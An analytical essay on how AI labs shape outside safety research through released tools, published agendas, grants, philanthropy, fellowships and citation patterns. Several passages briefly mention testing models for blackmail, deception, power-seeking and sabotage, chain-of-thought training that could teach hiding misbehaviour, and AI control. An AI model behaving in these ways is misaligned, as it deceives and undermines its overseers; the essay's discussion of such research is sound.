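Before Google DeepMind released its SAEs, cost had already steered outside researchers towards cheaper ways to study a model's internals, such as probes (simple classifiers that look for one chosen concept in the model's activity) and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to the activity to change behaviour). SAEs were more expensive, and Lieberum and colleagues thought the expense was limiting research outside industry. By paying for SAEs and releasing them, Google DeepMind removed the bias towards cheaper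 methods but may have introduced one towards SAEs. Whether that was an improvement depends partly on how useful SAEs are, which a later section discusses.

### What the main releases let people do

Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope in August 2024. Its main set has more than 400 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), or over 2,000 counting the versions with more and fewer active features. In December 2025 it released a set for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data for this set, roughly five times as much as for the first. The new set also has *transcoders* for every layer of all five models, while the first had them only for the smallest Gemma 2 model. Transcoders imitate a layer's computation, whereas an SAE only describes what is present at one point. Researchers can link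 transcoders together to follow how features in early layers produce features in later ones.

Anthropic released software for that kind of tracing in May 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) explains that a user types a prompt and gets an *attribution graph*, a partial map of the steps the model took to reach its output. The user can then change the strength of a feature and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote the library, and the group behind Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, built the interface. Anthropic also published graphs it had not analysed and invited outsiders to look for interesting circuits in them.

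The tools work on open-weight models, such as small versions of Gemma and Meta's Llama. Outsiders can't use them on Claude, Anthropic's own model, because Anthropic does not publish its weights. The Gemma graphs use transcoders from Gemma Scope. An outside researcher can therefore use Anthropic's method and Google's transcoders on Google's model, and each choice is sensible because they already work together. A researcher studying a model without ready-made transcoders would have to train them first.

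Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models' behaviour, so it also works on closed models that users can reach only through a paid service. To find out whether models will resort to blackmail to protect their goals, a researcher would normally invent a scenario, build a fictional company's email system and fill it with messages, run the models, read the transcripts and tally the results. With Petri, the researcher describes the scenario in ordinary language. One AI model, the auditor, then plays the users and simulates the software, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts. Anthropic says that testing an idea this way takes minutes of hands-on work.

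Petri comes with scenarios and scores as well as software. In its pilot, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models and scored traits such as deception, flattery and power-seeking. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more scenarios. Anthropic said its measures did not capture everything it cared about and that it expected users to refine or replace them. Many probably will, but the default scores are ready to use and let people compare their results with earlier ones, which is a good reason to keep them. Because Petri simulates users, it makes it easier to study how models behave in tests but doesn't help researchers find out what AI products do to real people.

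In the pilot, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation very provisional, but a company whose model comes first on its own test has an obvious credibility problem. In May 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic had transferred the tool's development to a nonprofit. Anthropic said the transfer would help people see Petri's results as neutral. It gives someone else control over future versions, but anyone who runs the original scenarios will still be testing for what Anthropic chose to test.

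OpenAI has mainly contributed models. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Both write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. OpenAI chose not to train the models to make this reasoning look good, because it thinks such training could teach a model to hide misbehaviour. It hoped outsiders would use the models to study how to monitor chains of thought. It also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in the models. Anyone could look for any problem, but judges from OpenAI and other leading labs helped decide which ones earned money.

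It is hard to tell how much outside work has followed from all this, because the labs are more likely to name users than to say how many there are. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, does not track downloads. Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination and on secrets that models keep, but does not say how many papers resulted. Early users of Anthropic's tool Petri included the company's own fellows, researchers in the MATS training programme and the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic, the institute later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

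Outsiders have also changed the circuit-tracing tools. Neuronpedia lists a project to find recurring patterns in attribution graphs and another to help people replicate interpretability papers. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, August 2025) introduced a joint post on the method's future by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire and the groups EleutherAI and Decode. Outside work also influences the labs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) presents the release as a response to a surge of work with SAEs. The first Gemma Scope may have helped to cause that surge, in which case the lab was partly responding to its own influence.

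### What the lists ask for

Each Gemma Scope paper ends with a list of open problems. Lieberum and colleagues chose problems they thought their tools could help with, so their list leaves out questions that need something else. But it also has a heading, "Red-teaming SAEs", for questions that could expose weaknesses in the method, such as whether SAEs find the concepts a model really uses. It also includes comparisons with steering vectors, which take less compute. Google DeepMind gave critics of its favoured method the means to test it, which they could hardly have afforded otherwise.

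The list changed in the second paper. In 2024 it had 25 questions, three of them about improving SAEs. In 2025 it had 22 and no heading for improvements, while questions about practical uses rose from four to seven. McDougall and colleagues explained that their views had changed over the year and that they were "less excited" about new SAE designs. A student who had chosen one of the three questions about improving SAEs in late 2024 could have been halfway through a thesis when the new list came out. According to the 2024 paper, one member of the team, Neel Nanda, wrote the original list. Nanda is among the best-known researchers in the field, so his judgement is valuable, but an outsider who treats the list as the considered view of a large lab will give it too much weight.

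Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) covers far more topics. It came from the company's Alignment Science team, which works on preventing catastrophes such as mass loss of life or a permanent loss of human control. The team often met researchers who wanted to help but didn't know how, and it framed their difficulty as the question of what technical work people can do today that AI developers will find useful for making their future systems safe.

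The areas it recommends are:

- *Capabilities*: measuring what AI systems can do in ways that track their effects on the world, since models soon reach the top score on most tests.
- *Alignment*: measuring whether a model is inclined to misbehave in situations that nobody has anticipated.
- *Model cognition*: finding out why a model produced an output, including how its persona affects its behaviour and when its chain of thought is a true account of its reasoning.
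- *Control*: deploying a model with enough monitoring and other safeguards that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- *Scalable oversight*: supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, who will sometimes reward wrong answers.
- *Adversarial robustness*: measuring the real harm that people can do by getting around a model's safeguards, and building defences that adapt to attackers.
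- *Other problems*: making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and preventing failures when many AI agents interact.

Anthropic made the list by asking team members to describe problems they considered important. It calls the result a "tasting menu" and says it is not comprehensive. It also says that the list goes beyond its own current work, and that many of the items are directions where the team would like to see progress but lacks the capacity to invest.

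That last statement weakens the simplest complaint about such lists, that they draw outsiders into work the lab is already doing. In Kitcher's model of the two research methods, the field gains when someone leaves the more promising method for the less promising one. If Anthropic's staff work on some of the listed problems and outsiders take up the rest, the field covers more. On mechanistic interpretability, where Anthropic has a large programme, the document mostly refers readers to that team's blog and says there is ample room for other approaches. The danger is that many outsiders will read the same list and choose the same problem.

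Choosing problems for their usefulness to developers narrows the list more than any missing item does. Regulators also need research to decide whether to allow a product, courts to decide who is liable for an accident, and the public to decide whether it wants the technology at all. Developers might find some of that research useless or unwelcome. The section on measuring alignment describes a model that could do great harm but generally doesn't in tests, and includes the question, "What could we do to feel comfortable widely deploying such a model?" Someone outside the company might ask what evidence should be enough to stop the deployment, and who should decide. The developer and the outsider could run the same experiments, but they would probably disagree about how much evidence is enough and what happens when it is missing.

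Anthropic doesn't apply the test strictly. It wants better measures of capability partly so that society can reach an expert consensus about where AI is going, which would serve governments as much as companies. The list leaves out law and economics because it is about technical work. It is also reasonable to ask that safety research be useful to developers, because a method that no developer adopts will not make any model safer. The framing does harm only if outsiders take a good answer to Anthropic's question as a list of what matters in AI safety generally.

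The other labs offer outsiders less of this kind of guidance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, is mainly a plan for technical work on the risks of very capable AI. It sorts these into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues are open about setting structural risks aside, but an outsider who assumed the plan covered the whole field would neglect them without having decided to.

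Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None" and points instead to the personal views of Boaz Barak, one of the company's researchers. The review also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything. If Altman has trouble directing his own employees, a list of open problems on a website may not steer outside researchers very firmly. Cheap tools may well have more effect, because they change how long a study takes, whereas a list only gives a reason to do it.

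### What outsiders don't see

Outsiders also choose problems by reading the labs' results, and the labs decide which results to publish. Transformer quotes a former OpenAI employee who called the company's review an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks. The accounts are anonymous, and the article includes no reply from OpenAI. But Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer who wrote publicly about working there, said in 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished.

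In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had become more reluctant to publish. It had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could release their work. Former staff said the company was especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. Google DeepMind told the newspaper that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. An embargo makes publication dates even less reliable evidence of who had an idea first.

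Labs leave many results unpublished because they are too small to justify the weeks it takes to write a paper, and withhold some because they would help people misuse a model. Whatever the reason, the effect on outsiders is similar. Suppose a lab tests 20 safety methods, of which ten work, and publishes eight of the successes and two of the failures. Outsiders see a success rate of 80 per cent when the true rate is 50. They may then put too much effort into methods of the kind the lab favours, and some will spend months repeating one of the eight failures the lab didn't publish.

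Outside researchers could correct for this if they knew how the lab selects what it publishes, but they usually don't. Labs evidently do release some bad news about their methods and products. Arb Research's list of 2025 papers includes a Google DeepMind report of negative results with SAEs and an Anthropic paper on how language models could become insider threats. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models and published what they found. But nobody outside the labs can say what share of the bad news they release.

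When a lab has published nothing on a topic, outsiders have even less information about whether to work on it. If the lab has never looked at the topic, it is a good choice. If the lab tried it and failed, it is probably a poor one. If the lab found something it does not want to discuss, the topic is perhaps the most important choice available.

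## How do grants, fellowships and jobs steer outside work?

Free tools make a project cheaper, but researchers still need salaries. Labs pay for some outside research directly. Much larger sums come, or may soon come, from foundations and individuals who owe their wealth to the labs, and the labs have less control over that money.

### Grants from the labs

In December 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. "Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and for the team working on it. University groups, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it as a stipend.

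The call named topics OpenAI wanted to support, including interpretability, scalable oversight and *weak-to-strong generalisation*, the study of whether a weak supervisor can bring out a stronger model's full abilities without passing on its own mistakes. OpenAI published its first paper on weak-to-strong generalisation the same day, along with code, so a student could immediately apply for funding to continue that work.

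Applications closed in February 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May, after both its leaders resigned. A student who had just started a doctorate on weak-to-strong generalisation could have had funding for only one of the four or five years the thesis would take.

The labs also pool money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists in late 2023. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at over $10 million. At first a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund, which put some distance between the companies and the choice of grantees. But before anyone applied, the companies had already chosen the fund's original purpose, which was to pay for better ways of testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

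More recent grants vary in how much control the company keeps. Thinking Machines Lab announced its credits soon after releasing two open-weight models, and its first group of suggested topics was about making such models safer to release. One idea was to fine-tune a model to get better at defending computer systems but hardly any better at attacking them. OpenAI gave up more control in February 2026, when it committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The fund makes grants of up to £1 million for independent research, according to gend.co's *OpenAI Funds Research*. In November, OpenAI promised $2 million to an international research network for tools to measure how AI affects children (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, 2026).

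These programmes total about $30 million over three years, including the philanthropists' share but not the Thinking Machines credits. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than ten times that amount in 2025. Direct grants from labs are therefore too small to explain much of what the whole field studies, although they could matter a lot for a narrow topic that few others fund.

### The OpenAI Foundation

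The OpenAI Foundation has far more money, and its first large round of grants had little to do with safety research. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* reports that over 3,000 organisations applied, with projects on AI literacy, civic life or economic opportunity. Outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final decisions. The winners could spend the money however they liked, and few of them specialised in technology.

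The foundation's AI Resilience programme is more relevant. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, but Zaremba did not say how much each would get. The foundation expected to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes within a year, and eventually $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research.

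Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to the OpenAI Foundation in March 2026 after more than a decade at the company, according to Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. For model safety, he wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and more alignment research. Some of that work could produce findings OpenAI would dislike, so the foundation is not simply buying help with the company's products. But the people in charge know the company's view of the field very well. In September the foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who also once worked at OpenAI, had joined its board.

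The foundation may also steer researchers by giving them resources other than money. OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* lists a job that involves managing the foundation's relationship with OpenAI, securing tokens (the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models) and model access, and working out how to supply grantees with such resources. Free use of OpenAI's models would make it cheaper to study those models than a competitor's, whatever the grant was for.

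### Anthropic's wealth after the stock-market listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of charitable money. At the closing price on 23 November, they were worth roughly:

| Source | Value | Who chooses the recipients | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $74 billion | Anthropic, which owns the fund | No timetable |
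| Shares pledged by staff, plus the company's match | $70 billion | The staff who pledged them | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | The founders | Up to a year after the listing for many of the shares |

The $70 billion staff figure is based on a TechCrunch estimate. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each that newer staff pledge, so most of that money would come from the company. The founders' pledge is the least certain of the three, because Anthropic describes it as voluntary and revocable in its filing for the listing.

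Anthropic's founders could donate nearly all their shares to outside researchers without necessarily reducing their own power over the company those researchers study. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, the founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. Each founder can help decide how to cast those votes while keeping only 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they held at the listing.

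Very little of this wealth has visibly reached safety research. The gifts Canelakes lists are $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. None of them is for outside research on how to make AI systems safe. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. Staff have probably given some of the proceeds to safety nonprofits, but there seems to be no public total.

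Anthropic's own fund may never do much for outside safety research. The company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that Anthropic does its safety and interpretability research in-house because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional charities or pay particular groups of people directly. The founders and staff are therefore more likely than the fund to change what outsiders study.

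Even a small part of the founders' money would be large by the field's standards. If the founders honour the pledge in equal amounts over 20 years, the shares keep their value, and a tenth of the money goes to AI safety, the field would get about $590 million a year. That is slightly more than all the funders in Manifund's table gave together in 2025.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is further from the labs' control. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has directed more than $8 billion across all its causes since 2014 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally.

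Coefficient has at times influenced researchers much as a lab does, by publishing a list of research areas it wants to fund. In early 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million in five months, four times the budget of OpenAI's Superalignment grants. Coefficient's own staff made the funding decisions.

Coefficient may have influenced the labs it funds or shares people with at least as much as they influenced it, so any overlap between its priorities and Anthropic's doesn't show that the funder follows the lab. Coefficient was funding AI safety before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to Transformer. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. These people have discussed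 the same questions for years. An outside researcher who depends on grants faces similar pressure whether the funder or the labs had more influence.

### Could one company's theory become the field's?

Anthropic's founders believed that a company worried about AI should build frontier models itself, partly because it needs such models to study their dangers. People who think this is a terrible idea seldom take jobs there. The company's success has made many of its employees rich, and some of them will fund safety research. If they mostly support work that fits the founders' view, such as alignment research and tests that developers can use, the groups doing that work will grow and train more people, while groups that think the labs should stop will have less money. This is Holman and Bruner's selection effect, except that the company has also selected the donors by hiring them.

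Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one conference on *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal is weak evidence for that, since a funder might doubt that the group's campaigns work.

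Anthropic staff who donate to AI safety probably disagree about it less than the public does, because they chose the same employer partly for its approach to safety. Staff will disagree more broadly about which causes to support, and Pollard describes charities for global health, poverty and animal welfare all preparing for donations. But a donation for malaria nets adds no variety to safety research.

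Anthropic's employees can also give independently of the company, including to its critics, and some of them know its faults better than any outsider. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic if employees used their money to improve their own industry, which they understand. He also warned that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky. The risk is greater while the donors' wealth is in Anthropic shares, because research that damaged the company would also reduce what they had left to give.

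Money can come from many funders, and recipients can turn it down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes no money from AI companies or their executives and told Transformer that it had declined other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from labs. In 2025 Coefficient acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

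The number of independent grantmakers matters more than the number of donors. Coefficient invites people giving more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and new donors who accept leave the decisions to Coefficient. If ten donors each put $10 million into one fund, a single team still decides which research to support. If they used ten independent grantmakers instead, a researcher rejected by one could try the other nine.

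The worry about Anthropic's money is reasonable, but it is a prediction, because most of the money has not been distributed yet. One test will be whether groups that recommend binding limits on the labs grow more slowly than equally good groups whose work the labs can use. Judging which groups are equally good will be hard, because the usual measure is the funders' own opinions.

### Fellowships and jobs

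Money also reaches young researchers through training programmes. The most direct example is Anthropic's fellowship, which began in 2025 and has offered each fellow $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 in total. The stipend alone is more than most American doctoral students get in a year. Anthropic staff pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one to develop with a mentor. Anthropic said in late 2025 that 80 per cent of the first group had published a paper and that 40 per cent had joined the company full-time.

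MATS is an independent programme that pairs new researchers with mentors for about three months, but many of its mentors work at labs, and mentors choose whom to take. In 2025, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, used LinkedIn profiles and personal websites to find out what people who had finished the programme before that year were doing. About 80 per cent were working on AI safety, and about 10 per cent on making AI more capable. Of those in safety, 34 per cent were at nonprofits, 27 per cent at companies, 15 per cent at universities and 6 per cent in government, while 18 per cent worked independently.

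Researchers who don't join a lab may matter more to the outside agenda than those who do, although people often focus on the talent lost to the labs. Nearly three-quarters of the MATS alumni in safety work were outside companies, and many had learned to do research from a lab employee. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is an extreme example of such a mentor. In 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported that he had mentored about 50 junior researchers, seven of whom worked at major AI companies. The rest could take what they had learned about which problems are worth studying to universities, nonprofits or their own organisations.

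These numbers don't measure how much mentors change people's research interests. An applicant who already loves interpretability will apply to Nanda, and Nanda will tend to accept applicants who are good at it. Comparing the later work of applicants whom a mentor narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected would help separate the mentor's influence from the applicants' existing interests and skills.

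The hope of a job can also steer people who never join any programme. Suppose 200 doctoral students want 20 jobs at labs, and each thinks a thesis on a topic the labs favour will improve their chances. If all 200 choose such topics, none gains an advantage over the others, and the 180 who aren't hired will have spent years on the labs' questions without the labs paying for any of the work.

Students may have good reasons to work on topics that interest the labs. A lab job pays several times what a university job does and comes with access to unreleased models. A student may also choose a topic because the labs' interest in it suggests somebody will use the results. That student is partly deferring to the labs' judgement and partly responding to an incentive, and might not be able to say which matters more.

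### Why academics embraced "mechanistic" interpretability

Saphra and Wiegreffe's line about advisors, grants and free pizza comes from *Mechanistic?*, their 2024 paper on how the word spread. They found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability":

- Research that identifies cause and effect inside a model.
- Any research on a model's internals.
- Research by a particular community that grew up around AI safety.
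- All interpretability research.

The first two are technical definitions and the other two are cultural.

Academics in natural language processing were studying the internals of language models well before the mechanistic interpretability community became prominent, and had held a regular workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. The newer community formed separately, with close ties to AI safety and to Anthropic. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". The community published much of its work on blogs and forums, and it attracted enthusiastic students and funding. Many of the academics responded by adopting the newcomers' label, even though they disliked having their own work ignored.

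In this account, incentives clearly changed what people called their work, but they may have changed the work itself much less. An academic who was already tracing how a model handles grammar could call the same project mechanistic interpretability and find more students. A count of papers by that label would then show a sudden rush into a new topic, even though some of them continued old research under a new name. Students without an established subject had more reason to change direction. Saphra and Wiegreffe write as members of the older community and offer a history, not a survey of motives, so their paper doesn't show how many people changed direction.

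### What industry money did to health research

Researchers have studied corporate influence on the choice of questions much more thoroughly in health. Fabbri, Lai, Grundy and Bero (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, reviewed 36 studies:

- Nineteen compared the topics of research with different sponsors. Companies tended to favour questions about products and activities that they could sell.
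- Seven used companies' internal documents, which described strategies for reshaping whole fields around topics that supported the companies' legal and political positions.
- Ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsorship could influence their priorities.

Fabbri and colleagues concluded that corporate interests can draw research away from the questions that matter most for public health.

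Companies' internal documents are the strongest evidence, because they record what the companies intended. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) used these documents to study the American sugar industry around 1970. The industry knew that sugar caused tooth decay, so it promoted research on ways to reduce the damage without people eating less sugar, such as a vaccine and enzymes to break up plaque. It also sent a government dental institute suggestions for a new research programme. The institute used 78 per cent of the submission in its call for proposals and left out research that could have harmed the industry.

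The other studies are less conclusive about agenda-setting. Comparing topics by sponsor can't show whether a company changed what researchers did or funded people who were already doing work it liked. Nobody seems to have done even this comparison properly for AI safety, although many papers name their funders.

The analogy with health research fails in two ways. First, a sugar company had little to gain from research into the harm sugar does, but a lab often gains from research into its models' faults, because a model that deceives its users or ignores instructions is also a worse product. Labs therefore have a reason to fund some research with unwelcome findings, though less reason to fund research on whether they should build the models at all. Second, the sponsors in Fabbri and colleagues' review were companies, whereas most of the money in AI safety comes from foundations and individuals,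 who can support work that no company would.

Health researchers also have a better standard for judging the result, because they can compare what gets studied with how many people each disease kills or disables. AI safety researchers disagree about which dangers are real, so it would be harder to prove that labs had drawn them away from the most important questions.

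## Do outside researchers follow the labs or lead them?

Safety papers are hard to compare by funding source but fairly easy to compare by where their authors work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington), and found that the companies' papers are cited far more. The companies are therefore prominent, but outside researchers follow them only if the companies' choices change what those researchers study. The best evidence of such influence comes from a few topics with a clear history.

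### Which papers get cited

Strauss and colleagues began with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They found most by searching OpenAlex, a free index of research, for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so they collected research by Anthropic and OpenAI from the companies' websites.

Strauss and colleagues then kept papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of about two dozen words, such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation". From the titles and abstracts of these papers, they used an OpenAI model to identify the ones that concerned safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. They also used the model to sort each paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or ethics and bias. They name different OpenAI models in different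 places, so it would be hard to repeat the sorting exactly.

To avoid double counting, the study divided each paper among its authors' employers. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half of the paper and half of its citations. On this basis, the companies produced 1,527 generative AI papers with an average of 78 citations each, and the universities produced 3,578 with an average of 22. These averages cover all generative AI papers, not just those on safety. Even after allowing for the category of each paper, the odds of being among the most-cited 1 per cent were about 4.5 times higher for a company paper.

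The average number of citations per paper differs greatly between companies. OpenAI's papers averaged 278, Meta's 196, Anthropic's 131 and Google DeepMind's 72, but Microsoft's averaged 32, about the same as the University of Washington's 30. A few famous papers also have a large effect on the averages. The data omit the citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, and including its roughly 13,000 citations would raise the companies' average from 78 to 87.

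Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities, mainly for work on alignment and testing. The universities published more safety papers, about 438 against 255 after adjusting for authorship. They also produced a much larger share of the research on ethics and bias.

None of this shows who followed whom. The citation counts come from Google Scholar and don't separate citations by outsiders from citations by other companies. Strauss and colleagues did not trace which group took up a topic first, and say they left the interplay between the two groups unexplored. They found surprisingly little co-authorship between the groups, which suggests that joint papers are not the main way companies influence these universities. A lab could still influence students who read its papers, use its tools or hope to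 work there.

The choice of universities matters too. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranks institutions by how many papers on large language models they published from 2019 to 2024. Companies led at first, but by 2024 Tsinghua, Nanyang Technological University, Zhejiang University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology were among the leaders. Strauss and colleagues' sample includes none of these four universities and no nonprofits. Universities rose in this ranking later than companies did, but that may be because they had to wait for models they could use.

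### Bias and high-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues report that company attention to bias has waned, while universities have continued to study it. This suggests that outsiders don't generally copy the companies, since university research on bias would then have declined too. They also say that only academics now work on bias. That may be an exaggeration, because their charts don't give figures for small categories, but the difference between the two groups is large.

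This is evidence against herding in general, but perhaps not against herding among people who call their work AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that safety research and ethics research form largely separate networks, with 83 per cent of links falling within one field or the other. Researchers who study bias may therefore pay little attention to the labs' alignment teams, and the labs could strongly influence safety research while barely affecting ethics research.

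Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with eight high-risk uses and problems. They found such words in 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. These are percentages of all generative AI papers, and many of the papers they found were not about safety at all. Only 26 per cent of the medical papers and 18 per cent of the finance papers were. Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives these rates:

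| Area | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
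| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The universities publish at two or three times the companies' rate on medicine and misinformation, but the companies publish at twice the universities' rate on accuracy. The two groups hardly differ in the last four rows, so the universities have evidently done little to fill the gaps that companies leave in those areas. This comparison doesn't show whether those areas deserve more work.

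We would expect that similarity if companies set the universities' agenda, but also if outsiders can't get the data. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it needs records of real conversations, which the companies have. Strauss and colleagues think this lack of access is a major reason for the gaps.

The keyword search is also crude. Its medical terms are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper that mentions only patients and diagnoses. Its terms for persuasion and addiction would miss a paper on "emotional dependence".

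Strauss and colleagues attribute the labs' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy concerned with existential risk, which they say spread through the labs and eventually into academia. But Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, the academics they name as sources of this philosophy, were writing about it before OpenAI or Anthropic had published anything. If the philosophy shaped the labs' research, academics influenced the labs first, and the labs may then have made the same ideas more respectable at other universities.

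### Who works on each agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is more useful for seeing who works on what. It divides the field into about 70 research agendas and lists people and papers for each, usually with funders and sometimes with an estimate of staff. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and they left out policy and most work on misuse. They started from about 3,300 links and did not add up public funding figures, according to *Methodology*, the review's account of how it was made.

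The largest agenda in the review's section on controlling models' behaviour is what Arb calls iterative alignment, or improving a model by repeatedly adjusting its outputs. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on it, mostly in the labs' own training teams, and that most of the industry funds it. This work is part of product development, so the labs would do it whatever outsiders thought. Unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a model, is much smaller, with 10 to 50 people. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian government institutes, and some of the labs.

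Control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research set out the approach in December 2023, in *AI Control*, and the labs took it up afterwards. Arb Research's review lists Redwood, the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic under control, but it records who is working on an agenda now and has little information on who started it. Comparing the review's annual editions wouldn't reliably show who came first either, because the reviewers change their categories every year and searched harder in 2025 than before.

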